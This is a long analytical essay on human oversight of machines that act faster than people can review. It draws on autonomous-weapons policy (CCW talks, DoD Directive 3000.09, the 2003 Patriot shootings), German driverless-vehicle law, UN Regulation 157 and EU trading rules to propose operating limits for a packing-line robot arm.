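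Some of the manager's judgements about the line stay true for longer than others, though. It will probably be true all shift that no item on the list weighs more than five kilograms, but the worker's hands may be clear of the bench one second and not the next. A limit set in the morning can protect the hands only if it is designed as if they were always in the way, for example by capping the speed and force of the arm whenever it is near the bench.

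The proposed ban on targeting people doesn't transfer to civilian robots. The ICRC's wording would prohibit weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. But a packing-line arm with a safety scanner slows down or stops when it detects a person's presence, and a care robot has to touch its patients.

### Control when nobody can stop a single action

The accounts disagree most clearly about a swing that reaches the worker before anybody can react.

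| Account | What it requires | Can it be met if nobody can stop the swing? |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable technology, informed users, timely judgement and potential to intervene, accountability | No, if each swing needs its own chance to intervene |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed decisions, enough information, tested weapons and trained operators | Yes, if the manager knew the risk and the arm was properly tested |
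| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | Yes, if the arm itself responds to the worker and somebody can answer for it |
| ICRC | Limits on use, with supervision and timely intervention | Only in part: the limits still work, but the intervention comes too late |

Roff and Moyes and the ICRC both call for a chance to intervene, so their standards depend on what counts as one action. The advocacy group Article 36 spoke of individual attacks, and an attack can include many shots. Navies already use defensive guns that fire too fast for anyone to approve each shot. For a robot that packs cartons, the equivalent of an attack could be a filled carton or a single swing of the arm. The word "output" in Article 14 leaves the same question open, and the weapons debate hasn't resolved it either.

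The ICRC's proposal to require both limits and supervision suggests a sensible compromise, although the ICRC doesn't put it this way. If the two work in combination, the weaker one is, the stronger the other must be. A robot arm that nobody can stop in time would need limits tight enough to make its blow harmless. If the arm is slow, the manager could allow it more freedom and rely more on the supervisor.

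Horowitz and Scharre's account is the easiest for a fast robot to meet, but this is also a weakness, because a well-informed decision to take a bad risk can satisfy it. Tracking is more demanding. The arm that swings at the worker's head would fail however much the manager knew, while one that reliably slows down without anyone's help would pass. That distinction seems more useful for judging a fast robot.

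### What states agreed in November 2026

No treaty yet settles which of these accounts is right. The latest CCW Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) likewise describes a two-year period for proposing rules that could be binding or optional.

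Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked the conference to start negotiating rules. The United States had proposed five years of talks about non-binding guidelines. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. NPR concludes that the weapons will remain "unregulated" for at least two years, but this is true only in the sense that they will have no special rules, because the general law of armed conflict already applies to them.

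The most recent agreed text is a report that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to his summary, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility. It leaves open whether the eventual instrument will be binding.

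The wording on the human role was in dispute until the end. The chair's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing law to the part on special duties for autonomous weapons. That made it look more like a new obligation. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye later said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use.

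The ICRC supported the draft of July 2026 as a basis for negotiations. It valued the draft's four specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice, and its ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also required testing in realistic and variable conditions, which the ICRC considers essential for meaningful control. But the ICRC asked for two things the draft lacked: a ban on targeting people, and an earlier restriction of targets to military objectives by nature, which had been removed.

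On 3 September, a day before the deadline, the chair presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the chair's explanation that because an understanding is "difficult to ensure", it was now enough that the matter "can be understood". The final report applies this to the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. On the packing line, a supervisor who could have read the manual would meet this standard without knowing how the arm behaves.

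Delegations met informally that evening to discuss the paragraphs on the human role. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. It still wanted negotiations to start from the resulting text.

Support for a treaty has grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready by August 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of all its parties. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the Review Conference, gives a higher figure for a broader question.

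Russia sees no convincing case for additional restrictions and, like the United States, thinks existing law is enough. Türkiye doesn't want the group's work to become the basis for a treaty. China welcomed the September report and called for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but didn't say in that statement whether the result should be binding.

Opponents of a treaty don't reject human control itself. In the September discussion, Russia called it an important element in complying with the law, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to states. The ICRC doesn't demand that a person approve each movement of a weapon. So the disagreement over a treaty is mainly about whether common limits should bind everyone and how strict they should be, and much less about reviewing each action.

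### Whether the phrase is too vague to test

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, observes in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase is popular although nobody agrees on what it requires. Governments with very different weapons programmes can all support it. The phrase also gives engineers no way to tell whether a supervisor who can stop a robot arm within 1.1 seconds has meaningful control, or whether the limit would have to be 0.5 seconds.

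Replacing "meaningful" with "context-appropriate" in the drafts hasn't solved this. The new term implies that the control required varies with context, but doesn't specify how. A side event at the September talks, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Defenders of the phrase can reply that it is meant to set a minimum standard, with states working out the details for particular weapons. A sea mine and a missile defence battery need different rules, and no single reaction time would suit both. Lawyers also work with words such as "reasonable" and "feasible" without attaching numbers to them. Crootof argues that states may interpret the phrase in different ways, but that the existing law of armed conflict limits how weakly they can do so, because people must still distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm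 to civilians and take precautions.

This reply has some merit, but the minimum will do little if each state chooses its own form of control and also judges whether that form is adequate. Austria warned in September against a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The word "effectively" in Article 14 is about as open, but a market surveillance authority or a court can reject the maker's interpretation of it.

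Each of these accounts suggests a test that the packing-line arm could fail, so a maker can use them without waiting for a definition. An inspector could ask the manager, without warning, how far the arm travels before it stops, and put a dummy hand on the bench to see whether the arm slows down. The inspector could also ask who approved the speed limit, and have that person explain what the arm does when a camera fails. Finally, someone could check whether the manager's limits are enforced by trying to run the arm after its approved shift has ended, or with an item that isn't on the list.

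## How militaries supervise weapons that react faster than people

Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can pick a target and fire without anyone approving the shot. These guns and missile defence batteries are the longest-running test of how people supervise machines that react faster than they do. The worst known failures came in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The inquiries found that the people supervising the Patriots had time to hold fire but had little reason to do so.

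### A ship's gun and a missile battery

A close-in defence gun is a ship's last protection against incoming missiles. The crew decide beforehand when to switch it on, in which directions it may fire and whether it may fire by itself. In automatic mode, its radar detects objects approaching the ship as a missile would, and the gun aims, fires and corrects its aim without human input. An officer can make it hold fire.

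The officer's time to stop the gun depends on the missile's speed. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the radar detects a missile 9 kilometres away and the gun can hit it from 1.5 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, the missile would reach the ship in 30 seconds, and the gun would open fire after 25. At 900 metres per second, it would arrive in 10 seconds and be within the gun's range for less than two of them. An officer who has followed the track from the start can probably still stop the gun before it fires, but one who reacts only to the sound of firing is too late.

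A Patriot battery defends a wider area with interceptor missiles. People decide where to put it, what it should protect and which flight patterns its computer should treat as a threat. The computer tracks and classifies everything in view. Depending on the mode, it either recommends a launch to the crew or launches by itself unless they stop it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the crew are a gate in the first case and a switch in the second.

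### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A ship's gun in automatic mode is therefore autonomous. It is also "operator-supervised" if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

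Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they are intended to engage equipment rather than people and they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The exemption removes only this approval, so the department must still document why the system qualifies, test it under realistic conditions and train its operators.

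The 2023 version extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. According to Breaking Defense, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks this makes it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The extension is harder to justify than the original exemption, because a late reaction now endangers a machine with no crew aboard.

The directive requires that the design of all these weapons leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't define the phrase. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the phrase calls for broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The directive's other requirements fit that reading. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions,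 and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The controls must make clear which actions are up to the operator and which the system will perform. A captain's decision to switch a ship's gun to automatic mode could therefore count as the human judgment for every shot until somebody switches that mode off.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clearing up its ambiguity. The think tank CNAS (2023) also noted that the wording had not changed, but said that changing it would have been very significant because it is central to the US position at the UN.

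A system qualifies for the exemption partly because attacks come too fast for people, but it counts as "operator-supervised" only if people can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the gun's target turns out to be a friendly helicopter, a supervisor who reacts to the first burst is too late. The department could argue that the supervisor can still prevent the second burst, or that an officer following the track has time to act before the first. Either may be true for a particular ship, but someone would have to show it with measured times, and the directive sets no figure for them.

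### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense's newer title) 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy.

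The order doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Switching a gun off after it has hit the wrong aircraft would count as corrective action. If the update relied on that definition alone, it would set a weaker requirement for supervised weapons than the 2023 text does.

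US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how its revised directive on autonomous weapons would prevent friendly fire by those weapons. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego credited the existing directive with procedures that keep weapons within geographic limits and allow people to terminate their use. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for a broader update that extends the definition to software that picks targets and directs other weapons, because such software increasingly makes the decision to strike.

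Congress may write its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft whose final passage is uncertain, and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members (British Ministry of Defence summary, quoted in The Register, 2004).

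According to that summary, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The computer's criteria for such missiles were also broad, covering models from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

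On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated the Patriot's performance in the war. It warned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was also "largely automatic", and its operators had learned to trust the software.

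The board considered this a suitable design for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about 0.005 per cent of flights. But those two errors made up 18 per cent of all Patriot engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Patriots had engaged 900 missiles, the same two errors would have made up about 0.2 per cent.

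An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

The board recommended more operator involvement and control through changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system. The Army later added satellite radios that connected Patriot battalions to the headquarters with authority over identification and engagement, and it improved the software that identifies and classifies aircraft. These measures gave crews another check on an aircraft's identity, but did not make them react faster.

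The investigation also supports the case for automation. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged caused damage or casualties. The board proposed giving people more control over the system's major actions, but did not propose that they take over the whole process.

### Whether a veto that lasts seconds is control

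Defenders of these weapons argue that people control them before the attack begins. The captain decides that there is a threat, switches on a gun that fires only at fast objects closing on the ship, and switches it off when the threat has passed. Defenders see the officer with the hold-fire button as an additional protection, so they find it acceptable that the officer has only ten seconds to use it. Requiring approval for each shot would mainly help the attacker, who could fire more missiles than the crew could approve interceptions.

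Critics reply that a veto nobody has time to use exists in name only and lets a military claim human supervision without providing it. They first raised this concern about defensive guns and now also raise it about the choice of targets for attacks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics made that case at a hearing in Washington in September.

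The Tornado case supports the critics' conclusion, but for a somewhat different reason. The crew had enough time to stop the launch, since one minute is 24 times the 2.5 seconds that road engineers allow for a slow driver to react. But they had no good reason to stop it, because almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misjudged it, and the one independent check, the identification signal, had failed. Another minute watching the same screen would have helped only because the aircraft was about to turn.

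The defenders' position also has a weakness, because limits set in advance control a weapon only as long as they fit the situation. In 2003 they didn't fit, because people had chosen the classification criteria and the degree of automation for a different kind of war. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 wouldn't have prevented this either, since it depends on what a weapon is *intended* to hit, and both Patriot batteries were trying to hit missiles.

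Limits set in advance seem to me the better basis for control at these speeds, but only if someone has the duty to check them against current conditions and the authority to change them. In Kuwait, that person could have asked on the second day of the war why the battery should assume that an object coming from the direction of a friendly air base was a missile. A person can answer that question because it can be worked out over hours rather than seconds.

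The Tornado was flying towards its base, so the most useful limit would probably have been a protected corridor for returning aircraft, which the board later recommended.

### The US-Chinese agreement of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account on 20 November, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a fuller quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026).

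Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, but no written text appears to be public. Both reports rely on Bessent's account, so it is unclear whether China would describe the commitment the same way.

Without a text, nobody can tell what the agreement would change for a ship's gun. Firing at one incoming missile may not be a "major" military action. If it is, "involved" could mean approving the shot, watching with a button to hold fire, or having switched the gun on an hour earlier. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was involved by any of these definitions. Bessent's quoted remarks also don't explain how either country could check whether the other is complying.

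### What a warehouse, hospital or street robot lacks

Automatic defence is easiest to justify at sea, where few civilians are nearby, targets are distinctive and the crew can switch the gun off once the danger has passed. Civilian robots rarely work in these conditions.

| Condition | Ship's gun | Warehouse robot | Hospital robot | Street robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few bystanders | Usually, on the open sea | Only in a fenced area | No | No |
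| Easily recognised targets or hazards | Mostly: fast objects closing on the ship | Partly: shelves and boxes, but not what workers will do | No: patients, staff and visitors all move differently | No |
| Short activation | Yes, while a threat lasts | No, whole shifts | No, often day and night | No, hours at a time |
| Trained people nearby | Yes | Mostly | Staff only | No |

The warehouse comes closest, because its owner can put up a fence, keep visitors out and train everyone who enters. A hospital can't fence off its patients, some of whom can't step aside or may grab the robot for support. A street robot encounters children, dogs and cyclists that haven't been trained to be around it.

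The longer a machine stays on, the less the person who approved its use can foresee what it will encounter. A captain who switches on a gun for 20 minutes can judge what is likely to fly past in that time, but a hospital manager who approves a delivery robot for a year can't foresee every corridor that will fill up with beds.

Civilian robots have a large advantage over weapons because their fastest automatic reaction can usually be to stop, which is harmless. If a warehouse robot stops for a false alarm, it delays work by a few seconds. A ship's gun has to fire quickly, even though firing is dangerous, because the crew may die if it wrongly holds fire. A care robot that has to catch a falling patient is an exception among civilian robots, since stopping would let the patient fall.

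The Patriot missile system in 2003 is a better comparison for a street robot than the ship's gun. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate per flight was enough to kill three people. If a street robot passes 4,000 people a day and makes a dangerous mistake with one in 20,000, it will endanger somebody about every five days.

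## Deciding what people approve when they cannot review each action

A hospital manager can't foresee everything a delivery robot will encounter, but can still decide that it must drive at walking pace, carry no more than ten kilograms, stay off the children's ward and get a new permission every month. These decisions set the robot's operating limits, which are the tasks, places, speeds, forces and durations within which people allow it to act alone. People can spend hours deciding on these limits, however fast the robot moves.

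### Decisions before, during and after operation

Before a packing-line robot arm starts, the plant manager can decide what it packs, where it may reach, how fast it may move, how much force it may use, and who may stand near it. These are the only human decisions that help against harms that happen too fast for a supervisor to stop. If the motor drives enforce a speed cap, the cap works even if the arm's neural network misreads an image or learned something odd in training. Decisions made beforehand don't account for later changes, such as the arrival of a temporary worker who has never seen the arm. They also don't account for dangers that the limits don't measure, so an arm moving slowly can still cut someone if it is holding a kitchen knife.

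The supervisor can start the arm and, while it runs, pause it, answer its requests and tighten its limits. Starting it is more than a formality, because that is when someone can check the assumptions behind the limits against the actual bench. People who decide during operation can catch slow faults and odd situations, but not a fast swing. The arm also won't alert them to a fault it doesn't recognise, such as mistaking a hand for a carton.

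Afterwards, people can review the records and withdraw permission. This is the best time to find patterns that nobody would notice from a single action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a software agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. On the packing line, the arm might place each heavy carton acceptably, yet put nearly all of them where the worker has to twist to reach them. But a review comes too late to prevent the first injury, and reviewers can find only what the records contain.

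### Judging possible behaviour in advance

The same paper builds a theory of anticipatory oversight from the idea of setting limits in advance. It starts from an older account by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns for next time. The more a machine does by itself, the less a person can usefully monitor, so it matters more to plan and teach beforehand and to learn afterwards.

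People therefore judge possible behaviour before it happens. They write down what the system is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when no rule applies, and when it must call a person. After the system runs, they compare what it did with what they wrote and revise the text before the next run. The paper sets out three design requirements for making this work and links each to abilities that Article 14(4) requires supervisors to have.

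| Requirement | Example on the packing line | Ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Articulability: people can express the limits with their reasons and exceptions | "Slow at this bench, because a worker's hands are there" | (c) Interpret the output |
| Inspectability: people can compare behaviour with the limits, patterns included | A weekly chart of near misses, instead of 7.2 million commands | (a) Understand and monitor |
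| Modifiability: people can change a limit and rely on the change taking effect | A lower speed cap applies from the next shift, without retraining the network | (d) Override and (e) stop, together with technical barriers and triggers that call a person |

The mapping leaves out point (b), awareness of automation bias. This matters because someone who wrote the limits may trust them too much.

Articulability also fits robots less well than it fits software agents. The paper rejects mechanisms that reduce reasons to a closed list of rules, because an office agent has to weigh one consideration against another. For an arm beside a worker, a fixed rule is an advantage, because nobody wants the network to weigh the speed cap against a backlog of work. The document that people read should still give the reasons. If the worker moves to the other side of the bench, a manager who knows why the speed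 limit was set will see that the area it covers has to move too.

The paper concludes that companies should defer deploying systems that can't meet its requirements, and that the record of agents now in use suggests they don't meet them. The conclusion could be less strict for the packing-line arm, since a speed cap is much easier to specify and check than an office agent's discretion.

### Situations nobody foresaw

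Limits set in advance are weakest in situations that nobody imagined. According to the paper, nobody can be expected to write a complete list of these, so it offers three remedies: revising the limits after each round, having the system call a person when something is new to it, and holding the person who set the limits answerable even if they did nothing wrong. That person could have taken precautions earlier, so they owe an explanation but don't necessarily deserve blame.

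None of these reliably prevents the first accident. Revision protects the next worker, and answerability gives the injured worker somebody to question. Calling a person would help before the accident, but only if the robot can tell that a situation is new. Sharma and Pursiainen are sceptical that AI systems can do this in crises. They warn that an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically when no adequate rules exist for the conditions it faces.

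Robots have a fourth remedy that the paper, written for software agents, doesn't discuss at length. Some limits work even when nobody foresaw the problem. Suppose the gripper catches the lanyard around the worker's neck. A speed cap gives the worker a little longer to pull free, and a force limit of 100 newtons stops the arm from pulling harder than the weight of about ten kilograms. That pull is still dangerous to a neck, so the remedy is partial.

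The wording of a limit matters for the same reason. A limit that lists what is permitted also excludes dangers nobody thought of. For example, "only these 40 items" rules out a leaking battery, which "no solvents" would allow.

### What road traffic and stock trading rules ask of people

Lawmakers have already decided what people should do about vehicles and trading programs that act without approval for each step. The table lists what three sets of rules require of a person.

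| Rules | What a person must do | In what time |
|---|---|---|
| German law on driverless vehicles | Assess proposed manoeuvres and release safe ones; switch the driving function off when the vehicle signals the need; assess status signals; contact passengers after a safety stop | Switching off and contacting passengers without undue delay; no figure in seconds |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Take over the driving when the car asks | The car may not start its fallback stop until at least 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure |
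| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading | Set limits before trading; monitor in real time; act on alerts; cancel open orders in an emergency | Alerts within 5 seconds of the event; action as soon as possible; cancellation immediately |

None of them asks anybody to approve each steering movement or each order.

### The technical supervisor in German law

The German government's bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021) replaced the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off from outside and approve manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to drive in its approved operating area without constant monitoring. The supervisor doesn't steer it, and *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, 2024) lists "no remote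 driving" as a principle. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since 2025.

Suppose a van blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line. Because continuing would break a traffic rule, the vehicle must first enter a minimal-risk state, which means stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data for judging it. The law does not need to set a deadline in seconds here, because the vehicle is standing still.

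The bill would have obliged the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment, but it didn't require the assessment to be favourable. Parliament's transport committee corrected this in Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The supervisor now has to assess the manoeuvre and may release it only if it doesn't endanger traffic. The committee also let passengers switch the vehicle off.

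German law also requires the vehicle to check the supervisor's instructions and refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a survey of current law by the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The vehicle must also stop safely if it loses its radio link or reaches the edge of its operating area. The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage regardless of fault, while the supervisor is liable only for a culpable breach of duty. The keeper must also insure the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021). These rules make the supervisor less likely to bear the liability for the system's failures.

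A robot maker could copy several of these rules: the robot asks only once it has reached a safe state, it refuses dangerous instructions, including those from people, and the people at risk can switch it off. The rule on withdrawing permission is also worth copying. If an authority revokes approval for a vehicle or its area, the vehicle stays off the road during any appeal.

Stopping at the roadside is usually a safe default for a car, but some robots are not safe at a standstill. The traffic code also helps determine when a vehicle needs a person. No such code exists for packing boxes, so the manager has to write down when the robot arm must call for a person.

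### Ten seconds to take over a car

UN Regulation 157, by contrast, keeps a driver in the seat. It covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It must intensify this signal within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins to stop by itself, normally at least ten seconds after the first signal. If a collision is imminent, the car reacts without waiting for the driver.

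German law lets the driver of such a car turn their attention away from traffic but requires them to take over without undue delay when asked. Few drivers will get to do this. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approval for such systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

Ten seconds is longer than the seven that takeover experiments commonly allow, but the figure doesn't apply directly to a factory. The packing-line arm makes two and a half movements in ten seconds, and at full speed it would cover 15 metres. The rule also relies on the car detecting its own limits in time and on the driver already knowing how to drive, whereas few supervisors could guide a seven-jointed arm by hand at short notice. The fallback does apply to a factory. If nobody responds, the machine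 makes itself safe and never treats silence as approval.

### Limits on every order in algorithmic trading

Trading programs resemble fast robots more closely, because they can send many orders before a person has read one. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 therefore requires investment firms to use software that checks each order's price, value and volume against limits before sending it. Another limit caps the number of messages. The software also counts how often a trading strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, disables the system until a designated employee switches it back on.

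People still oversee the trading, but at a slower pace. The trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor it, and alerts must appear within five seconds. A "kill function" lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. If the firm still wants to send an order that the controls have blocked, risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it as a temporary exception for that trade.

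Robot makers could borrow the repetition counter and the procedure for exceptions, but the check on each order is harder to imitate. An order includes its price and volume, so software can judge it before it takes effect, but software can't determine from a list of joint angles how hard an arm will hit something. A robot's limits therefore have to depend partly on the speed and force that sensors measure during the movement. Five seconds is also too slow for an alert about a robot's movements, since the arm's controller issues 250 commands in that time. An arm that receives a stop signal in mid-swing also keeps moving until its brakes stop it, whereas cancelling an open order removes it.

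### Operating limits for the packing-line arm

The plant manager could write the following limits for the arm. The figures are illustrative, and a real plant would replace them with measurements.

| Subject | Limit | What ends the permission | Who may widen the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 40 listed items, up to 5 kg each | Unknown item or more than 5 kg: the arm leaves it on the belt | Plant manager, after 200 test grips |
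| Place | The space above one bench, up to 60 cm high | Arm reaches the boundary: protective stop | Plant manager and safety engineer together |
| People | One trained worker at the bench | A second person within 2 m of the arm's reach: protective stop | Plant manager and safety engineer together |
| Speed | 0.25 m/s with anyone within 2 m of the arm's reach, otherwise 1.5 m/s | Any excess: protective stop | Safety engineer, after a new stopping test |
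| Contact force | 100 newtons | Any excess: the arm stops and backs off | Safety engineer, with the maker's written consent |
| Grip | At most 5% above the value measured for that item at installation | Any excess: the arm sets the item down and pauses | Safety engineer, after inspecting the gripper |
| Time | One eight-hour shift, with a supervisor at the post | End of shift, or supervisor away for 30 seconds: the arm sets the item down and pauses | Plant manager, for one shift at a time |
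| Requests | Six an hour | Seventh request: pause until a technician finds the cause | Plant manager |
| Protective stops | Two a shift | Third stop: the arm stays off | Safety engineer, after reading the records |
| Software | The tested version | Any update: all permissions lapse | Plant manager, after repeating the tests |

The worker and the supervisor may pause the arm or tighten any limit at any time, but nobody may loosen a limit while the arm is running. Without that rule, a shift manager would be making decisions about the worker's safety while under pressure from a late lorry.

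A walking person and the arm together cover 1.3 metres during an automatic stop from full speed, so a distance of two metres leaves a margin. Contact is still possible at 0.25 metres per second, because the arm takes a quarter of a second to stop and a hand moving at two metres per second covers half a metre in that time. The force limit therefore has to make contact harmless, and whether 100 newtons is low enough depends on which part of the body the arm hits.

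The low speed can reduce output. The arm has four seconds for each item, enough for a round trip of at most one metre, and less once gripping and releasing are counted. If the belt is too far away for that, the firm will pack fewer cartons, and a manager who approves these limits is also approving that reduction.

The grip limit is measured from the value at installation so that small daily changes cannot add up unnoticed. A grip that tightens by half a per cent an hour gains about 4 per cent in a shift. If the comparison started afresh every morning, the arm would never reach the 5 per cent limit, and after ten shifts its grip would be almost 50 per cent too strong.

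The manager should add to the list that the arm may lift heavy items no more than ten centimetres above the bench, because the speed limit covers the arm but not what it drops. A five-kilogram box that slips from the gripper at 60 centimetres lands at about 3.4 metres per second, nearly fourteen times the speed allowed for the arm. From ten centimetres it lands at 1.4 metres per second, which can still hurt a finger.

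### Limits too broad to mean anything

The manager could also have written that the arm may pack "suitable goods at an appropriate speed with trained staff present". An inspector could not prove that anyone had violated such a limit. A numerical limit can also be useless, for example if it caps the arm's speed at 1.5 metres per second and the arm can't move any faster than that.

A technician can test a robot arm's limits by checking what the arm was allowed to do yesterday but is not allowed to do today, or by looking for events that ended a permission. If a limit hasn't stopped the arm in six months, the arm may be behaving well or the limit may be far too wide. The technician can find out which by giving the arm a six-kilogram box that the limit should stop it from lifting. If a limit is so narrow that the arm stops every few minutes because the worker's elbow crosses a line, someone will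 eventually tape over the sensor.

### Requests that people approve unread

A supervisor may not have time to review each request properly if a robot asks often, even though frequent requests may make it look more closely supervised than a robot that rarely asks. Suppose the arm asks whenever it is unsure of its grip, which happens with one item in ten, or 720 times a shift. Reviewing each request properly for 20 seconds would take four hours of the shift and leave the supervisor little chance to watch the arm. Clicking "approve" after two seconds would take only 24 minutes. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts can overwhelm operators and delay their responses, though they don't measure the effect.

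Under the limit of six requests an hour, answering requests properly takes 16 minutes a shift. The limit also forces someone to deal with the cause of the requests. If most of them concern wet cartons, the manager can take wet cartons off the list. But a technician could also meet the limit by raising the arm's confidence scores, so that it sends fewer requests and drops more items. Every review should therefore show the number of dropped items next to the number of requests.

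German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, along with commands that people sent from outside. The same records on the packing line would show how long the supervisor took to answer each request. Two hundred approvals in a row, each given within two seconds, would be good evidence that the supervisor was not reading the requests.

### Gradual widening without a new assessment

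Suppose the arm works well and the safety engineer raises its speed near the worker by 10 per cent a month. Each step looks harmless. After a year, the arm moves at 0.78 metres per second instead of 0.25, and its automatic stop takes almost four times the distance. Its kinetic energy has risen nearly tenfold without anyone having decided that such an increase was acceptable.

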